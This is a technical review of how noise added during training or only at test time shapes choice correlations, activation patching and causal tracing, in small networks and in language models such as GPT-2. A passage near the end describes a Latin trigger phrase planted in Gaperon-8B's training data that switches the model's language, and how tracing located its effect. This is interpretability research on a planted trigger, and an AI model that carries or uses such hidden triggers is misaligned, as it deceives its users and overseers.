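Xie and colleagues added the noise inside the activation function, before the function turns a unit's summed input into its activity. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) reports that this placement often determines whether a recurrent network performs better with or without its training noise. Networks with noise inside the function typically performed best at the noise level used in training, while those with noise outside it performed best with none. The experiments covered approximating mathematical functions, navigating a maze and a single-neuron regulator.

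Noise moves a network's fixed points, the patterns of activity in which the network tends to settle. Training with noise adjusts the weights to these shifts, so removing the noise afterward biases the output. The shifts resemble those calculated earlier for rectifiers.

This complicates the interpretation of matched noise. The correlations describe the noisy network, which in some cases is the only version that works properly. An ablation with the noise switched off could give a different answer because the network settles into a different pattern, even if both measurements are sound. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* examines performance rather than individual units, so the size of this effect on choice correlations is unknown. It may well be negligible in networks with as little variation as those of Xie and colleagues.

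Noise during learning can more directly affect which units track the decision. *Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation* (Engel, Chaisangmongkon and colleagues, 2015) describes a model cortical circuit that learned to sort directions of motion into categories as rewards strengthened or weakened its connections. Neurons between the sensory and decision layers developed stable responses to the categories if their fluctuations were correlated with the choices. Those correlations emerged as the feedback connections from the decision neurons to these neurons changed.

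In Engel and colleagues' model, a neuron's choice probability helps determine what it learns. Noise added after training could not have this effect, because learning is over. Most artificial networks calculate their weight changes from gradients and don't need correlations between a neuron's activity and the choice, so the result applies mainly to models that learn from reward in a similar way.

### RTNet and learned noise

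Training can also set the size of the noise. In 2024, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev built RTNet, an image classifier whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers (*The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*). During training, RTNet learns the average of each weight and how much it varies. To make a decision, it draws a new set of weights, processes the image and adds the result to a running total for each answer, repeating this until one total reaches a threshold.

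RTNet belongs in the matched regime because it uses the learned noise when it makes decisions. Rafiei and colleagues first tried something closer to test-only noise, training an ordinary network and then adding the same amount of noise to every weight. This was too little for some weights and too much for others, and combining repeated samples often didn't improve accuracy.

The final model gave two different answers to the same image 20 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people. The study tested 60 people and 60 separately trained networks on recognising handwritten digits partly hidden by visual noise. Both people and networks were less consistent when the images were harder or when speed mattered more. Rafiei and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy, response times and confidence with human data, but did not report correlations between units and choices.

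Such correlations would need careful interpretation because RTNet's training changes the noise as well as the weights, whereas training in the two-unit example could change only the weights. RTNet's training should favor keeping the noise small wherever it would cause errors. A unit might then have a low choice correlation because the network depends on it heavily and training has made it reliable. An experimenter who took the low correlation as a sign that the unit was irrelevant would make the opposite mistake from the one in the test-only example.

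Noise in the weight from unit A to unit B also makes B's activity vary from trial to trial, but not A's. A might be essential to the decision and still have no choice correlation, because its activity doesn't vary.

### Noise as a way to produce errors

Researchers who model behaviour sometimes add noise because their trained networks perform too well. In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks of 100 units on seven arbitrary items with a hidden order from A to G. The networks learned which item was higher in each neighbouring pair, such as A and B. They then had to compare items that had not been paired in training, such as B and D.

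Many networks answered every pair correctly without noise, which left no errors to compare with those of people and animals. Kay and colleagues therefore raised the noise in steps, from a standard deviation of 0.5 up to 5. They stopped when a network's accuracy was below 96 per cent on the easiest pairs but still above 50 per cent on the pairs used in training. They then ran each pair 500 times.

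"Mismatched noise" is the best description here, because most of the noise was added after training, but probably not all of it. The standard simulations already included noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the networks may have learned with some noise. The test noise was 2.5 to 25 times as large.

The noisy networks made fewer errors on items that were further apart in the order, as people and animals do. This is probably because distant items produce a larger difference between the two outputs, which noise is less likely to reverse. Adding noise after training is a reasonable way to study this pattern, because the errors reflect how large the network's margin was on each pair, but it would be less suitable for ranking units. Kay and colleagues analysed the networks' internal activity with the noise switched off, so their account of how the networks compare items does not depend on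 correlations with the added noise.

On about 10 per cent of the noisy trials, neither output reached the threshold for a response, and Kay and colleagues assigned the choice at random. These random choices would pull a unit's choice probability towards 0.5 if it were calculated from these trials. The difference between the two outputs would be a better measure because it has a value on every trial.

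There are other ways to give a network realistic error rates. The models in *Mixed recurrent connectivity in primate prefrontal cortex* were trained only until they were right about 70 per cent of the time, like the monkeys in the experiment. The researchers varied two settings, including the noise in each unit, to match the noise correlations in the monkeys' neurons. *Distributed context-dependent choice information in mouse posterior cortex* describes a network trained on the animals' actual, inconsistent choices instead of the correct answers. The difference between its scores for left and right then followed how often the animals made each choice. But without internal noise, a network like this gives the same scores every time it receives the same input, so repeated trials can't be used to calculate a choice correlation.

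### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured choice correlations in the same architecture under matched noise and under test-only noise. The reversal in the two-unit example is a mathematical result, and nobody seems to have tested how often it occurs in large trained networks.

Findling and Wyart made the closest comparison of timing, testing the same noise in networks trained with and without it. Their comparison covers only the decision as a whole and doesn't show which units the variation came from.

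The closest evidence on how individual units relate to later activity comes from *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026). Its networks learned to classify handwritten digits with Gaussian noise in their units, and the training method used the units' fluctuations to estimate the weights of later connections. Accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary training with two or three hidden layers, but the gap was 1.9 points with four. The estimated weights were also less accurate in deeper networks, with the lowest correlation at the end of training falling from 0.997 with two hidden layers to 0.943 with four. Fluctuations can therefore be used to learn a good deal about the weights of a noisy network, but the experiment had no condition with noise only at test.

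Estimating weights is also less sensitive to timing than calculating correlations. In the two-unit network trained without noise, the covariances with the decision variable are 0.5 for A and 4.5 for B. Dividing them by the units' noise variances of 1 and 9 gives the correct weight of 0.5 for both. The disagreement between the regimes appears only when we treat the correlations as a measure of importance.

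A direct experiment would train pairs of networks from the same starting weights, one with noise and one without, and test both with the same unequal noise. It would need many pairs because the result can depend on the starting weights. Within each network, researchers could compare each unit's squared choice correlation with its share of the response to a small change in the input, calculated from the unit's gradient and signal slope. If the noise within a layer is nearly independent, the linear theory predicts that the two should roughly agree after training with matched noise. After training without noise, the noisiest units should have squared correlations larger than their share of the response. Repeating the test with much smaller noise would separate two possible causes of this mismatch, because a mismatch due to weights that hadn't adapted to the noise should remain, while one due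 to activations outside the training distribution should shrink.

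## Can test-only noise make an irrelevant unit look relevant?

Test-only noise can give a high choice correlation to a unit that plays no part in any of the noise-free network's decisions. Unlike unit B in the earlier example, which supplied half of the response to the image, a unit that was silent throughout training supplies none of it. The silent unit can still have a connection to the output, though, and noise added to the unit at test time affects the output through that connection.

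### A silent unit with a leftover weight

Suppose a readout has two units. Unit A carries the signal and has a weight of 1. Unit S is a rectifier whose summed input is negative on every training image, so its activity is always zero. Its outgoing weight started at a random value of 0.8.

Training without noise leaves that weight at 0.8. Gradient descent changes an outgoing weight in proportion to the unit's activity, which is zero for S on every image. S's incoming weights don't change either, because a rectifier with a negative input passes no gradient back. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a unit inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) notes that the weights connected to a rectifier stop updating once its input is negative for every sample.

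After training, the experimenter adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the activity of both units and presents the same image many times. The noise in A typically moves the decision variable by 0.5, and the noise in S moves it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The standard deviation of the decision variable is therefore √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64, so the choice correlations are 0.5/0.64 = 0.78 for A and 0.4/0.64 = 0.62 for S. The choice probability of S is about 0.79. The noise in S causes 39 per cent of the decision variable's variance between trials, even though S contributes nothing to the network's response to the image.

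*A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) points out that inactive units contribute nothing to a trained network, so a developer can remove them. Removing S would not change any answer on the training images, but it would raise A's choice correlation from 0.78 to 1. Two networks that agree on all ordinary inputs can therefore give different results in the same noise experiment.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a small network with a silent unit to study activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another. For an input x, the network's three hidden units have activities of x, 0 and x. Their readout weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x. Makelov and colleagues call the middle unit dormant because the values it takes on ordinary data make practically no difference to the output, but other values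 would change it. If we add independent noise of equal size to the three hidden units, their choice correlations are 0, 0.89 and 0.45. The dormant unit therefore has twice the choice correlation of the third unit, which carries the entire signal.

### How training can remove the leftover weight

If the same noise is present during training, S is active, and its weight initially adds 0.8² × 0.25 to the average squared error. The weight has no offsetting benefit, so training shrinks it. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent removes about 0.5 per cent of the weight on an average step. The weight falls from 0.8 to 0.48 after 100 steps and to 0.005 after 1,000, and the choice correlation also falls towards zero.

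Weight decay has a similar effect without noise, though it may be slower. On every step, the usual form multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and a decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1, 10,000 steps reduce S's weight to 0.29 and its choice correlation to 0.28. After 50,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the original weight is left. A long training run with weight decay should remove most of this artefact. The exception is a unit that falls silent near the end of training, because few steps remain to shrink its weight, which may have grown large while the unit was useful.

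The artefact is also harder to see in a wide layer, where starting weights are usually small. Suppose 300 of a layer's 1,000 units are silent, with leftover weights of about 0.03, and the squared weights of the other 700 add up to 1. With equal noise in every unit, the silent units together cause 21 per cent of the decision variable's variance, but each has a choice correlation of only about 0.03, which would take more than 5,000 trials to distinguish from zero. The more visible effect would be to lower every working unit's correlation by about 11 per cent. A silent unit with a correlation of 0.62 is more likely in a small network.

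### Different noise moves different units

Test-only noise can make a constantly active unit look relevant, as it can a silent one. Suppose we add a unit K to the readout, with an activity of 2 on every image and a weight of 0.4. It adds a constant 0.8 to the decision variable, which the readout's own constant term can cancel. Training without noise determines only the total of these constants, so K's weight need not shrink. K doesn't help to tell one image from another, and fixing its activity at its average changes nothing. Fixing it at zero would lower the decision variable by 0.8 and might change many answers, so K's apparent relevance is an artefact only if the question is what distinguishes the images.

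The table shows each unit's choice correlation on an image that gives A an activity of 1. S has a summed input of −2, and the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. "None" means the unit's activity practically never varies.

| Noise | A (informative) | S (silent) | K (always on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, added after the activation function | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian, added before the activation function | 0.93 | None | 0.38 |
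| Dropout at a rate of 0.5 | 0.78 | None | 0.62 |
| Gaussian, multiplying each activation | 0.78 | None | 0.62 |
| Gaussian, added to the readout weights | None | None | None |

The effects of dropout and multiplicative noise grow with a unit's activity, so they spare S and disturb K strongly. Noise in the readout weights doesn't change the activity of any of the three units, so there are no choice correlations to measure.

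The table also shows why training with dropout offers limited protection. Dropout would shift K's constant contribution to the readout's constant term, which has no noise, and K's weight would go to zero. But dropout never changes S's output, so S would keep its weight of 0.8 unless weight decay removed it. S would then still look relevant if the experimenter tested the network with Gaussian noise after the activation function.

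Noise added before the activation function leaves a silent unit almost always inactive only if the unit is well below its threshold. At a summed input of −2, S is active on about 3 trials in 100,000. At −0.5 it is active on 16 per cent of trials, and its choice correlation is 0.19.

A unit exactly at its threshold is even more vulnerable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with three rectifiers whose outputs add up to a score. The third rectifier outputs zero on every natural input. When they added the average difference between two classes to an input from one class, the score crossed into the other class entirely because of the third rectifier.

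Random noise has a similar effect in their network. On one natural input, the summed inputs of the three rectifiers are 0.25, −0.5 and 0, so the first rectifier alone produces the score. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the four units in the previous layer, the third rectifier switches on in half the trials. The third rectifier then correlates with the score at 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the first.

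### Relevant to which network?

One could object that S is not an artefact, because it does drive decisions in the noisy network. Suppose the decision variable for an image is 0.3 without noise, so the answer is "cat". With noise of 0.5 in A and S, the answer changes to "dog" on about 32 per cent of trials. If each trial is replayed with the same noise in A but none in S, the answer differs from the original trial about 19 per cent of the time. S therefore has a causal effect on the decision, through a connection that exists in the original network.

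Researchers have had a similar argument about patching. Makelov and colleagues studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence. They patched a layer that earlier work had found to make no significant contribution, using activity from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. Copying the whole layer's activity did not weaken the model's preference for the right name, but copying activity along a single direction, found by optimisation, reduced the logit difference between the names by 47 per cent. They called this an illusion because the direction combined activity that does not pass through the next set of weights with a dormant component, and the patch used variation in the first to activate the second.

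In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and called such effects "simply facts about how networks work". They considered the evidence weak because the patches changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. They also showed that the proposed test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation. In the small network that outputs x, the third hidden unit carries the signal, but removing the part of its direction that the readout weights ignore also removes 80 per cent of the patch's effect.

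The disagreement about the silent unit disappears once we say whether we mean the network with noise or without it. S is relevant to the noisy network, where its fluctuations move decisions, but irrelevant to the noise-free network, where it doesn't help determine the answers to ordinary inputs. An engineer whose analogue chip is always noisy needs to know about the first kind of relevance. Someone who adds noise to a deterministic network as a measuring tool usually wants to know about the second, for which the correlation of 0.62 is misleading. Grant and colleagues similarly argue that whether unnatural activity in patching is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

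The distinction matters less in animals because their brains are never free of noise. It also matters less in artificial networks that always run with the noise they were trained with.

It is unclear how often dormant units in real networks affect experiments. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra units in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The units were silent on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen then trained patches to switch the models' choice between "he" and "she". When the planted units produced unusual activity in individual units, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful patches got most of their effect from the planted units.

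In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches depended heavily on units outside their normal range. This check would have missed unusual combinations of individually normal values. Liu and Chen found possible exceptions in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, when they kept the search from using the most natural directions.

These figures are not estimates for random noise. Optimisation can produce patches that act through dormant units, because it rewards any route to the desired output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a learned patch outperforms copying the whole state, most of the excess is explained by objectives that reward larger effects. Random noise isn't optimised, but when it is added after the activation function, it pushes every silent unit out of its normal range. The low rate for standard patches is therefore little reassurance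 for an experiment with added Gaussian noise.

### Errors that remain after training with noise

Training with matched noise removes S's leftover weight because that weight has no use, but it can't remove the weight of a unit that is silent on the test image and useful on others. Suppose unit F has an activity of 1 on half the training images and should add 1 to the decision variable on those images. Training without noise gives F a weight of 1. If the experimenter then tests the network on an image where F is silent, with noise of 0.5 in both F and A, F's choice correlation is 0.71, even though F contributes nothing to the noise-free decision on that image.

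Training with this noise reduces F's weight to 0.5, which balances the noise F adds on every image against the signal it adds on half of them. F's choice correlation on the same test image is still 0.45. If F is active on only 4 per cent of training images, its weight and choice correlation are both 0.13. Matched training therefore helps most with units that are rarely needed, but additive noise can still make a specialised unit look relevant to inputs unrelated to its speciality.

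Shared noise causes a different error. Suppose unit U carries half of A's activity, including half of A's noise, plus independent noise of its own. If the total noise variance is 1 in each unit, their noise has a correlation of 0.5. The readout can get all of U's information more accurately from A, so training with this noise gives A a weight of 1 and U a weight of zero, apart from the slight shrinkage. The decision variable is then A's activity, and U has a choice correlation of 0.5 and a choice probability of 0.73 even though it doesn't influence any decision.

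When the weights start at zero, training without noise gives A a weight of 0.8 and U a weight of 0.4, which makes U's choice correlation even higher, at 0.76. So matched noise removes U's influence on the decision but only about a third of its choice correlation.

### How neuroscientists dealt with the unread neuron

In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis simulated this problem with 1,000 neurons that responded to the direction of self-motion. They divided the neurons into two pools of 500 and let only one pool influence the decision. Neurons with similar preferences shared noise, even across pools. The ignored neurons still had choice probabilities different from 0.5, and the difference was larger when noise correlations depended more strongly on similarity of preference.

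Some neurons in the monkey brain's area MSTd respond both to what the animal sees and to signals from its balance organs. Some of these neurons, called opposite cells, prefer leftward motion according to one sense and rightward motion according to the other. In monkeys, opposite cells had choice probabilities above 0.5 when the animal judged its motion by balance, but below 0.5 when it judged by sight. In a simulation where these cells had no influence on the decision, their choice probabilities still averaged 0.62 for balance and 0.37 for sight, because they shared noise with cells that the decision used. A simulation that gave them some weight in the decision, without this shared noise, produced a similar pattern.

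Gu and colleagues therefore compared the simulations with other measurements. In the simulation with ignored cells, shared noise was assumed to depend only on how similar two neurons' balance preferences were, but in 127 pairs of recorded neurons it also depended on how similar their visual preferences were. Motion judgments in that simulation were also much better by sight than by balance, with thresholds of 1.2 and 2.2 degrees. The monkeys' thresholds were nearly equal, at about 2.1 and 2.0 degrees, and the simulation that gave the opposite cells moderate weight came closer, at 2.4 and 2.3 degrees. When the simulated monkeys had both cues, only the version with ignored cells split the choice probabilities of opposite cells into two clusters, which the recordings did not show.

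The evidence favours a real contribution from the opposite cells, though shared noise was necessary in both simulations. Gu and colleagues also tried a hybrid model in which the opposite cells influenced the decision and shared noise with the other cells. Its choice probabilities looked largely as if the opposite cells had no influence, so strong shared noise can hide a real contribution as well as make one appear where there is none.

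### A useful unit with no choice correlation

Matched training can also produce a unit that matters to the noisy network but has no choice correlation. The earlier unit B is an example. It carries no signal, but it gets a weight of −0.5, compared with 1 for A, because it cancels part of A's noise. Both units have a noise variance of 1, and their noise correlation is 0.5.

B's covariance with the decision variable is zero because its own negative weight contributes −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and the noise it shares with A contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. B therefore has a choice correlation of 0 and a choice probability of 0.5. If the experimenter fixes B at its average while A stays noisy, the standard deviation of the decision variable rises from 0.87 to 1, and the network makes more mistakes on difficult images.

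In the noise-free network, B has the same activity for every image on this scale and there is no noise to cancel, so fixing B at its average has no effect. A choice correlation of zero is therefore correct for the noise-free network but wrong for the noisy one, the reverse of what happened with S.

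## What happened when language models were traced with Gaussian noise?

In language models, the best-studied use of test-only noise is causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added Gaussian noise to the words that name the subject of a sentence, then looked for internal states that could restore the right answer. Later researchers disrupted the answer by substituting ordinary words instead of adding noise, and sometimes found different components.

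### How causal tracing works

The main experiments used GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". The method needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter records the model's internal state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". An embedding is the vector of numbers that represents a token before the first layer.
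3. In the restoration run, the experimenter keeps the noise but puts back the clean state at one token in one layer. Later layers continue from this mixture of clean and noisy states.

A state's effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer above its level in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 sentences, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss.

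Each layer of GPT-2 has attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. If the embeddings average near zero, adding this noise makes an embedding about 3.2 times as long and turns it by about 72 degrees. GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, but the tracing noise is about nine times as large as the noise from dropout and of a different kind, so the weights had little opportunity to adapt to it.

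### Restoring a state instead of correlating it

Causal tracing averages over the draws of noise, which removes the fluctuations that a choice correlation depends on. The noise is there only to damage the answer, so that restoring a component can repair it. The components are also usually larger than single neurons. Grant and colleagues point out that patching works on layers, attention heads or single neurons, but Meng and colleagues mostly restored the whole state of one token or the outputs of several layers.

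Restoration avoids one error of the correlation method. Unit U from the last section correlated with the decision only because the same noise affected both, so restoring it would have no effect.

A unit that is inactive on a clean run can still appear to drive the decision when noise is added. Suppose the decision variable is A − 0.8S, and on a clean run A is 1 and S is 0. Noise in an earlier layer lowers A to an average of 0.2 and raises S to an average of 0.5, so the decision variable falls from 1 to −0.2. Restoring A to its clean value recovers 0.8 of the lost 1.2, and restoring S recovers the other 0.4. Although removing S from the clean network would change nothing, S accounts for a third of the recovery because the noise activated it.

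### Does the kind of noise matter?

Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing with other kinds of noise. Uniform noise between −3 and 3 standard deviations had smaller effects than the Gaussian noise, but they were still large enough to trace. This may be mostly because the uniform noise was smaller, with a standard deviation only 1.7 times that of the embeddings.

Noise with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings also gave usable traces, but with smaller effects. Ordinary Gaussian noise with the embeddings' standard deviation hardly damaged the answer, although its total variance is about the same. The matched noise may do more damage because it lies in the directions along which real words differ, or because its mean isn't zero.

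In another check, Meng and colleagues added noise to the token after the subject as well as to the subject itself. The effects were somewhat smaller but still concentrated at the subject's last token, so that token does not stand out merely because it is the last noisy one. The pattern was also similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), with the noise adjusted to the size of their embeddings. Meng and colleagues describe causal tracing as robust to different noise configurations.

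The size of the noise clearly matters, but how precisely an experimenter has to choose it is less certain. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the model can recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. They attribute this to a 2023 study by Zhang and Nanda, but that study used noise of three standard deviations in all its experiments. The direct evidence is Meng and colleagues' own test at one standard deviation, a much larger reduction than the warning describes.

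All these checks compare one kind of noise with another. A distortion common to every kind would not show up in them.

### Swapping in a related word

An experimenter can also disrupt the model's answer by replacing the subject with another familiar one, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The corrupted sentence is then still ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared such swaps with Gaussian noise on several tasks in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

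For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as in the original study, but the peak was hardly visible with swaps. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak, depending on how many layers they restored together.

Restoring several layers at once also enlarged the peak. When noise was used and five layers were restored together, the peak was 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The apparent importance of the middle layers therefore depended on the experimenter's choices to use noise and to restore several layers at once.

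Noise does not always give the higher peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, but for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda say they are not claiming that the results from noise are illusory.

They then looked for important attention heads in three tasks. The first was the earlier task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", this time in GPT-2 small. They either added noise to the second "John" or swapped it for "Mary". In the second, the same model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, and the swap changes "45" to "01". In the third, a four-layer model completes the description of a computer function.

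Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect. The table lists the heads they found when they measured effects by logit difference. "9.1" means head 1 in layer 9, counting from zero, and a minus sign marks a head that appeared to work against the right answer.

| Task | Noise and swap | Swap only | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
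| Names | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | None | 3.0 |
| Later year | 7.10, 9.1, 10.4 | 6.9, 8.11 | 0.9, 8.10, −6.1, −8.6, −9.5 |
| Function description (last token) | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 3.7 and four negative heads |

In the name task, the methods agreed on seven of the eight heads. They agreed less when Zhang and Nanda instead measured the probability of the right name. With that measure, swaps still identified heads 8.10 and 9.9, but noise did not. Head 9.9 is one of three "name movers", which copy the right name to the output.

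The results for the later-year task were less consistent. Earlier work with more sophisticated methods had found heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. Swaps found all four, while noise missed 8.11 on every measure and picked out several heads the earlier work had not. Zhang and Nanda call these results extremely noisy.

The experimenters missed some heads because of which names they corrupted, not because they used noise. Neither method identified the other two name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, when they corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted the first two names instead, they found all three using noise, on every measure.

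### Broken mechanisms or missing information?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution and so disrupts its normal mechanisms. They offer three observations from the name task as tentative evidence.

The first concerns head 0.10, which helps on clean prompts by detecting that a name occurs twice. Under noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and restoring its clean output made the right answer less likely. The head is in the first layer and receives the noisy embedding directly, so the noise may have kept it from detecting the repeated name.

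On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed. Under noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the repeated one.

This almost equal division of attention is weak evidence of a fault. If noise hides whether the second mention was "John" or "Mary", the input no longer shows which name to copy, so dividing attention this way is sensible. A model trained with the noise might do the same.

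The third observation is harder to explain by missing information. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This fully restored the logit difference in the swapped sentences (1.04, where 1 is the clean value), but only about half of it in the noisy ones (0.49). Other noisy signals were apparently still reaching the name movers.

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, provide a different kind of evidence that models process noisy activations unusually. They disturbed the activations at one sentence in eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. All eight could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and the researchers ruled out lower sentence likelihood as the explanation. These results show that the models could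 detect the noise, but not that it would change which components a tracing experiment finds.

Noise and swaps may also give different results because they remove different information. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" reveals components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect a political leader or indicate that the answer should be a country. Strong noise can remove all of this information. Part of the higher peak for landmarks might therefore be a real contribution from layers that detect a landmark in a city, which the swaps could not reveal because the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum share that property.

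### Later experiments with noise

A larger model, Gaperon-8B, gave a clearer example of noise hiding a contribution. Its developers had planted a Latin phrase in the training text that makes the model switch from English to French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) replaced the phrase's embeddings either with Gaussian noise or with common English words such as "the" and "of". They then restored the clean state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time.

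At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, restoration recovered 47 per cent of the effect with English words but only 1 per cent with noise. According to Kulumba and colleagues, the signal was still incomplete at that depth, and the heads in the next layers could not complete it because the other tokens held only noise.

They also found that noise produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, in 6 of 10 test cases. They say that noise inflates the estimates for early layers, but at layer 3 it did the reverse and made a useful state look almost irrelevant. Their main account of how the trigger works was the same with both methods.

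*Evidence-RL* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images. It replaced the model's internal representation of the image region containing the evidence with Gaussian noise, zeros or an average representation, then scored how well the resulting effects discriminated, where 0.5 is chance. Gaussian noise scored 0.629, zeros 0.641 and the average 0.669. These small differences only weakly favour the average.

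Researchers still disagree about whether to use noise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) traced models with the original settings of three standard deviations and ten draws. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same rule to a newer type of language model, calibrating the noise to each model's embeddings. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) avoided noise because of the off-distribution problem. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding components, swaps inputs instead, citing the argument that this limits each component to values it would produce on real text.

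### A component's effect depends on the others

Even without noise, a component can have very different effects depending on how the experimenter measures it. The experimenter can restore its clean state in a corrupted run, as in causal tracing, or put its corrupted state into a clean run. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two effects differ by an interaction:

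effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For example, suppose the output is the product of two components, m × b, and both equal 1 in the clean run. The table shows what happens to m when corruption lowers both components to the same value.

| Corrupted value of m and b | Effect of restoring m | Effect of corrupting m | Interaction |
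|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two effects are nearly equal under mild corruption. Under complete corruption, restoring m has no effect because b is still zero, even though m is necessary in the clean network.

If either component alone is enough for the right answer, restoring one recovers the answer completely, while corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged because the other is still intact. The interaction is then negative.

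Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of the pattern in the table. Let δ_M be the change in the component between the clean and corrupted runs, and δ_B the change in everything that reaches later layers by other routes. If the output is a smooth function of the layer's state, the interaction is

δ_MᵀH̄δ_B

where H̄ is the average curvature of that function. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear between the clean and corrupted states. Otherwise it can be no larger than the two distances multiplied together and by the largest curvature. When the researchers gradually moved the activity of six GPT-2 heads from clean to corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

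They compared the two rankings of attention heads on several tasks. On the name task, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the correlation with three unrelated names was only 0.15.

When the corrupted sentence contained three unrelated names, restoring head 9.9, the name mover that Zhang and Nanda sometimes missed, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, which placed it twelfth. Nine heads that help detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads when the researchers corrupted them, but only one did when they restored them, because the corrupted sentences contained no repeated name.

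A group of heads can change from helpful to harmful. Earlier work had identified 26 heads that perform the name task. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when those 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were already corrupted. This may be relevant to head 0.10, which also appeared harmful only in a damaged network.

Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring a component's state while the rest of the network is noisy, so its result does not directly include the interaction term. A component that needs other clean components will therefore seem unimportant. Layer 3 of Gaperon-8B is probably an example.

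Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted their sentences by changing words, so their figures do not apply directly to Gaussian noise. Noise of three standard deviations moves the embeddings far, so interactions could be large, but the formula sets only an upper limit on their size.

### No model trained with the noise

None of these experiments clearly identified a component that was an artefact of the noise. In the name task, every head found with noise belongs to the group identified in earlier work, so the errors there were a wrong sign and some missing heads. The extra heads found in the later-year and function-description tasks are more likely to be artefacts, but confirming this would require showing that removing them leaves the clean model's answers unchanged, which Zhang and Nanda did not test.

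We also cannot tell from these experiments how much of the disagreement comes from the timing of the noise, because none of them included a model trained with the same noise. The noise was unfamiliar to the models, but it also destroyed information about the subject that training cannot restore.

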